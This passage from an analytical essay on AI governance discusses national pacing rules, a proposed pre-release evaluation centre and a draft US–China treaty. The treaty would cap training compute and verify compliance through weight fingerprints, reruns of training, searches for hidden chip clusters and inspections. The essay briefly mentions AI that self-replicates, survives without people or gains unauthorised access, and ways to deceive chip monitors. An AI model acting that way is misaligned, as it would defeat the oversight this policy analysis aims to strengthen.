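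Courts, published reasons and the same standards for equally capable models would help guard against regulatory capture. So would letting states keep stricter laws, because a company would then have to win over many regulators instead of one. An agency with the power to stop a company can also misuse it for political ends, by blocking a critic's model and approving a friend's. Because of risks like these, Fist, Khan and colleagues are uncertain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* whether pacing would do more good than harm. They would begin with thresholds for dangerous automated research and give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Incentives are harder to abuse than a power to forbid, but a company that expects a decisive lead may not respond to them.

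The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, a government centre, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

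The centre need not have an enormous staff. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each releases a major model every three months and the centre assesses each model for four kinds of risk, it would carry out 80 assessments a year. METR's assessment at Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, so a team of that size might manage four a year. The centre would then need 20 teams, or 80 specialists. That is a small agency by government standards, but recruiting would be difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring the same people.

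The centre's deadline is a bigger flaw than its headcount. If a model may go on sale whenever the centre misses the deadline, companies gain by submitting models all at once and answering questions slowly. The law could instead keep each model off the market until the centre finishes. An underfunded centre would then cause long delays unrelated to danger, and companies would have good reason to lobby for its funding.

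The third objection is that strict rules would let China catch up. The Trump administration began from this view. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, its July 2025 plan described a race for global dominance that a hands-off policy would win. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has since argued for milder rules by citing the risk of losing the lead. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China down directly. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights and research secrets, and make it harder to train new models on the outputs of American ones. Preserving the lead this way would give American companies time to be careful.

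Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. How large it has to be depends on what the law stops. A ban on releasing a model costs its developer sales, but the company can keep training and stay just as far ahead in capability. The ban may even help preserve the lead, because Chinese developers can't learn from the answers of a model they can't use. A halt to training, however, shrinks the lead each month. The objection is therefore weak against Amodei's June plan and considerably stronger against his November principles and the Sanders–Casar bill, under which American training could stop while Chinese training continued.

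## Agreements between governments, and how they could be verified

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A longer pause needs an agreement among many governments, and each will want proof that the others are keeping it.

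### Which countries have to take part

A few countries matter most because they have nearly all the leading developers or make parts that every AI chip needs.

| Country | What it has | What it would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the leading developers, the chip designer Nvidia, and most of the world's AI chips | Proof that China isn't training in secret, since a pause would give up the American lead |
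| China | The closest rival developers and a growing chip industry | Access to foreign chips, an equal say, and limits on what inspectors see |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI | Security, and a way to take part although few states recognise it |
| Netherlands and South Korea | The only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and most production of the special memory that AI chips use | Continued sales, and protection from retaliation by customers they cut off |
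| Other countries with data centres | Smaller but growing stocks of chips | Continued use of chips and AI services |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers access to AI chips as the main reward for joining. Members could normally buy them from each other, while outsiders normally couldn't buy any. This access would be valuable to China, since US export controls restrict which chips it can buy. Chipmaking machines would stay harder to get, because a country could use them to build its own factories and then leave the treaty.

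The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto, though they could add members. That gives both a reason to join but leaves other countries with little say. The Toda Peace Institute would rather involve the United Nations and give the power to restrict dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. Taiwan could follow its own nuclear precedent. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

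### Why the draft treaty limits computation

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their draft agreement, probably the most detailed published so far, would limit training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry it out |
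| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Nobody may carry it out |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Governments can instead agree on a compute limit in advance, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones.

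Both proposals still use tests. Under the draft treaty, a technical body could pause a permitted run, or every run of that kind, if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. This would be an evaluation-triggered pause agreed between governments, but it would cover only models trained with less compute than today's frontier models. The body could also test finished models to see whether the compute limits were still low enough. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP matched scores that previously required 10²⁴ FLOP, regulators could cut the limit to a fifth of its previous level.

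A compute limit would prevent people from training many harmless models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using it, but without a special exemption nobody could train another model with that much compute, even if tests showed such models to be harmless. The halt would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, without any finding of danger, and might last decades.

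The limit also fails unless governments restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60. Since the banned and unmonitored levels are a factor of 100 apart, the time it takes for progress to cross that gap is

log 100 / log (yearly factor)

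If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, a 100-fold gain takes 4.2 years; if it improves by a factor of 60, the same gain takes just over 13 months. After that, anyone could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP models without telling the inspectors.

The draft agreement bans or controls work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Governments would enforce this through interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside some organisations. Governments have controlled nuclear research in similar ways, but proving that nobody is working on an idea is much harder than counting chips.

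### Testing the right model hard enough

Suppose the United States and China agreed to pause scaling when any model reached a stated level of hacking ability. To verify a result below that level, each country would have to know that the other had tested the model it actually trained and had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

Inspectors can already detect whether a developer has swapped or altered a model between training and testing. When training ends, they record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and they check it again before the tests. But this wouldn't reveal that a developer had declared a weak model and kept a stronger one secret.

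The draft treaty lists a more demanding method, in which inspectors rerun declared work. During training, a developer saves copies of the model. Inspectors could start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next copy. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and inspectors rerun m of them at random, they find at least one false stretch with probability

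1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If 5 percent of the recorded stretches of a training run are false, rerunning 60 chosen at random gives inspectors about a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one. If the run has 1,000 stretches in total, the check would require 6 percent of the original computation. The reruns wouldn't match the records exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Inspectors would therefore have to allow small differences, which a developer might exploit to hide cheating.

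Rerunning also exposes the developer's training code and data. The draft gives the technical body's staff supervised access to both and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away. This helps keep files from being copied, but an engineer could still remember a clever training method. A frontier model's code, data and training methods are the secrets the United States most wants to keep from China. A sealed computer that reported only "match" or "no match" would reveal less, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it.

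No instrument can verify that testers tried hard enough to find a model's dangerous capabilities. A treaty can fix the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, but a government has the same reason as a company to test its own model half-heartedly, since a dangerous result could require a pause. Experts from a rival country would have every reason to look for danger, but they would also learn how good the model was at hacking, and their tests might reveal secret knowledge about weapons or software flaws.

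The draft avoids some of this by having the technical body's own officials run the tests. Governments might receive a summary but would not normally get access to each other's models. This protects secrets, but it relies on officials who would have to be as skilled as the best company testers.

The United States and China are only starting to compare evaluation methods. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. That could help them agree on what a test result means, but neither could yet check the other's results.

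### Finding a hidden training run

Honest tests of declared models are of little use if a country is training another one in secret. How hard the secret training is to detect depends on the number of chips. The table extends Scher and colleagues' assumptions for 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to larger clusters, on the assumption that speed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | How easy to find | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
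|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | Very hard | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

Satellite images can show the buildings, power lines and waste heat of the largest sites. Governments can also follow sales records, question technicians and inspect suspicious buildings. These methods exist today and would probably expose a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations before it finished. They are much less reliable for a run of 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips in a warehouse could complete in under two weeks. A low compute limit therefore leaves a larger safety margin but is harder to police.

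To address this, the draft would require every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be moved into declared facilities within 120 days. Finding them all would take a great deal of work. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1 percent of even the lower figure, those 1,000 chips would be enough for the 12-day run if someone gathered them in one place.

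Chips that report their own location would help, but chips secure enough for a treaty don't exist yet. Onni Aarne and others estimated that mechanisms that could resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues, who use that estimate, knew of no significant progress in the year or so after it was made.

Inspections would also reveal the locations of military data centres and perhaps of secret AI projects. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. However, the council must approve each one unanimously, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

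Whistleblowers may be the best check on a secret military project. The draft would offer asylum to them and their families, and forbid retaliation. This could work because a secret frontier project would need people with skills that relatively few have.

### Checking that the halt continues

Switching off the chips is the surest way to verify a halt, and inspectors could verify one this way with present technology. But it would also stop hospitals, businesses and everyone else from using AI on those machines. To avoid that, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model).

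One proposed method is to limit chips to slow connections with each other, because in 2025 training needed much faster connections than inference did. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, or build monitors into the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. A camera can show that nobody has moved a chip, but not what the chip is calculating, and Barnett reports that chip monitoring hasn't got beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

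Reinforcement learning can be harder for an outside monitor to distinguish from ordinary use than other kinds of training, because much of the work consists of running the model to produce answers.

A capability trigger also goes off only once the dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading public models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a pocket-sized drive. Even if a government deleted every copy, it couldn't prove this to a rival, because nobody has found a way to verify deletion.

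Inspectors would then have to check that nobody used the model for a banned purpose, such as research on its successor. That could mean examining what people ask it, which would expose private messages, company plans and perhaps military work. A monitor that only confirmed that chips ran approved models would be less intrusive, but it couldn't show how people used those models. A treaty with a capability trigger should therefore set it low enough that everyone can stop before training a model whose uses inspectors would have to monitor.

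### What happens after a breach

Some breaches will be accidents, such as when a company's run exceeds a limit without its government's knowledge. Under the draft, a government that discovers such a run must stop and report it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. If another country raises a concern, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.

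A cheating government could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run on a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s within the five days it has to reply to an accusation. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on the same cluster would take almost four months, which leaves time for an explanation, an inspection and a dispute.

If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. It asks countries not to treat a measured attack of this kind as an act of aggression.

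This threat might work against a smaller country, but it is hard to believe against China or the United States. Either could block a finding against itself in the council, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Scher and colleagues think strong verification and political will would be enough to stop rogue states, but that does not explain what would stop the two states in charge.

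Cutting off a country's chip supply is more credible but slow, because the country could keep using its existing chips for several years. Licences could act faster. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a country that broke the agreement would soon lose the use of them. But the power to withhold approval would also let a rival shut down part of a country's economy during an unrelated dispute, and hackers might try to steal that power. Licensing also wouldn't stop a violation that used older chips.

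### How governments could lose the option to pause

In August 2026, Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, identified 15 developments that could make a future agreement impossible even if governments wanted one. He also judged how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new kinds of AI or abilities gained by running models for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without people |
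| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; power spread among more countries |
| Possible | Ways to deceive chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of credible punishment |

These developments can reinforce each other. Missing chips matter more if training becomes efficient enough for a small cluster to produce a dangerous model, and even more if developers learn to combine many small clusters over the internet.

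The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is or when it might happen, and its classification rests largely on judgement. Its definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad, including any model that can substantially help to build a directly harmful one. Anthropic's models have crossed the company's threshold for automated research, so a developer may already have taken one of the nearly irreversible steps. Scher and colleagues could still write that using the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much.

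Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and therefore recommends acting early. This is partly an argument against relying on a trigger, since the warning might come after an agreement had become unenforceable. His immediate proposals are modest, though. He recommends that governments find out where chips are, keep chip production in few places, pay for research on monitoring, require developers to report capabilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals. Governments could do all of this without deciding to pause, and most of it would help them enforce an agreed trigger.

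### Where the talks stand

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they did not agree to limit development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

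The United States and China were still developing a direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The White House document didn't specify which incidents would require a call or which agencies would handle it, Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports.

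Even this channel needs a threshold for which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that the governments might warn each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A cross-border attack like July's on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, since the July attack hurt nobody and, by Amodei's account, did minimal economic damage.

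Triolo adds that both governments first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this, so even with a direct line to the Chinese government, US officials could fail to report an incident because the company involved hadn't told them about it.

Trump remains the main obstacle to a stronger agreement. Before the summit, he opposed new restrictions that might slow development, but said the authorities could intervene if necessary. China emphasised human control of advanced systems, which doesn't commit it to a pause either. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

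Britain has proposed an AI compact among the G20, whose members include the United States, China, South Korea and the European Union. The group therefore covers most of the chip supply chain, though Taiwan is not a member. It decides by consensus, so Trump could block a compact that required a slowdown.

In September 2025, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit. They have not done so. The idea has precedents in arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all treat some risks as intolerable, to be banned rather than managed. But a ban on, say, AI that copies itself without permission still needs a test for whether a model can do so, and a way for governments to verify the results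 in other countries.

### From a narrow ban to a full pause

Amodei describes four levels of international agreement, from a ban on narrow uses to a full pause. The first and last steps in this table follow his scale, and the steps between them are examples from the other proposals.

| Agreement | What governments would need |
|---|---|
| A ban on a narrow use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Mutual self-interest, since inspectors could hardly examine each other's command systems |
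| Warnings about accidents and advance notice of large training runs | Reports from companies, an agreed threshold and a working channel |
| A shared capability trigger or limit on the speed of progress | Comparable tests, access to models, and checks for hidden runs and banned training |
| A full pause | Control of nearly all AI chips, limits on research, and credible punishment |

The United States and China reached the first level in one area in 2024, when they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. They are now working on warnings about accidents, but not on advance notice of training.

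The largest step is from giving notice to accepting a trigger. Barnett argues that slowing AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, because a government that wants strong assurance has to know what chips are doing in both cases. A trigger therefore needs most of the inspections that a pause would. It restricts developers less in the meantime, since they can continue scaling until a model reaches the threshold.

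### Would a slower rival overtake?

The strongest objection to any shared limit is that the other side would cheat and take the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and must not waste their advantage in computing power.

How dangerous cheating would be depends on how fast a secret project could move. Suppose that the United States is L months ahead when both countries stop, and China secretly continues at a fraction v of its normal pace. China draws level after

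L/v months

If the United States pauses with a six-month lead and a rival's secret project runs at a third of the normal pace, the project will take 18 months to catch up. If inspectors found it within a year, the United States would still be at least two months ahead. Verification can therefore be imperfect and still make such a deal safe for the leader, as long as it detects a secret project before that project catches up.

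China would have no such margin because it starts behind. If the Americans cheated at the same rate for a year, their lead would grow from six months to ten months. Chinese leaders may therefore insist on stricter inspections of American data centres than American companies would like. The calculation is also much less reassuring if AI can speed up its own development, since a small hidden project might then move faster than the normal pace, shrinking L/v to weeks.

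The argument for a shared limit is that neither the United States nor China benefits from a lead in building something it can't control. In this version of the pausing game, each player stops if it trusts the other to stop. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated pause similarly, as a collective step that would depend on verification and on both countries taking part. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project considers American pacing quite valuable despite the threat from China, but wants it to become international as early as possible.

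On present evidence, an agreement to warn and notify is worth having even if the countries barely trust each other, because a country loses almost nothing if its rival fails to give notice. A shared trigger is a reasonable goal, but neither country could safely rely on one until monitors can distinguish permitted from forbidden work on chips. A full pause would require both governments to fear the technology more than they fear each other, and neither has shown much sign of that.

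American chip controls make this bargain safer but harder to reach. They slow any secret Chinese project, which gives inspectors more time. But access to chips is the best reward the United States can offer China for accepting inspections, and each chip sold under the deal would slightly speed up a secret project.
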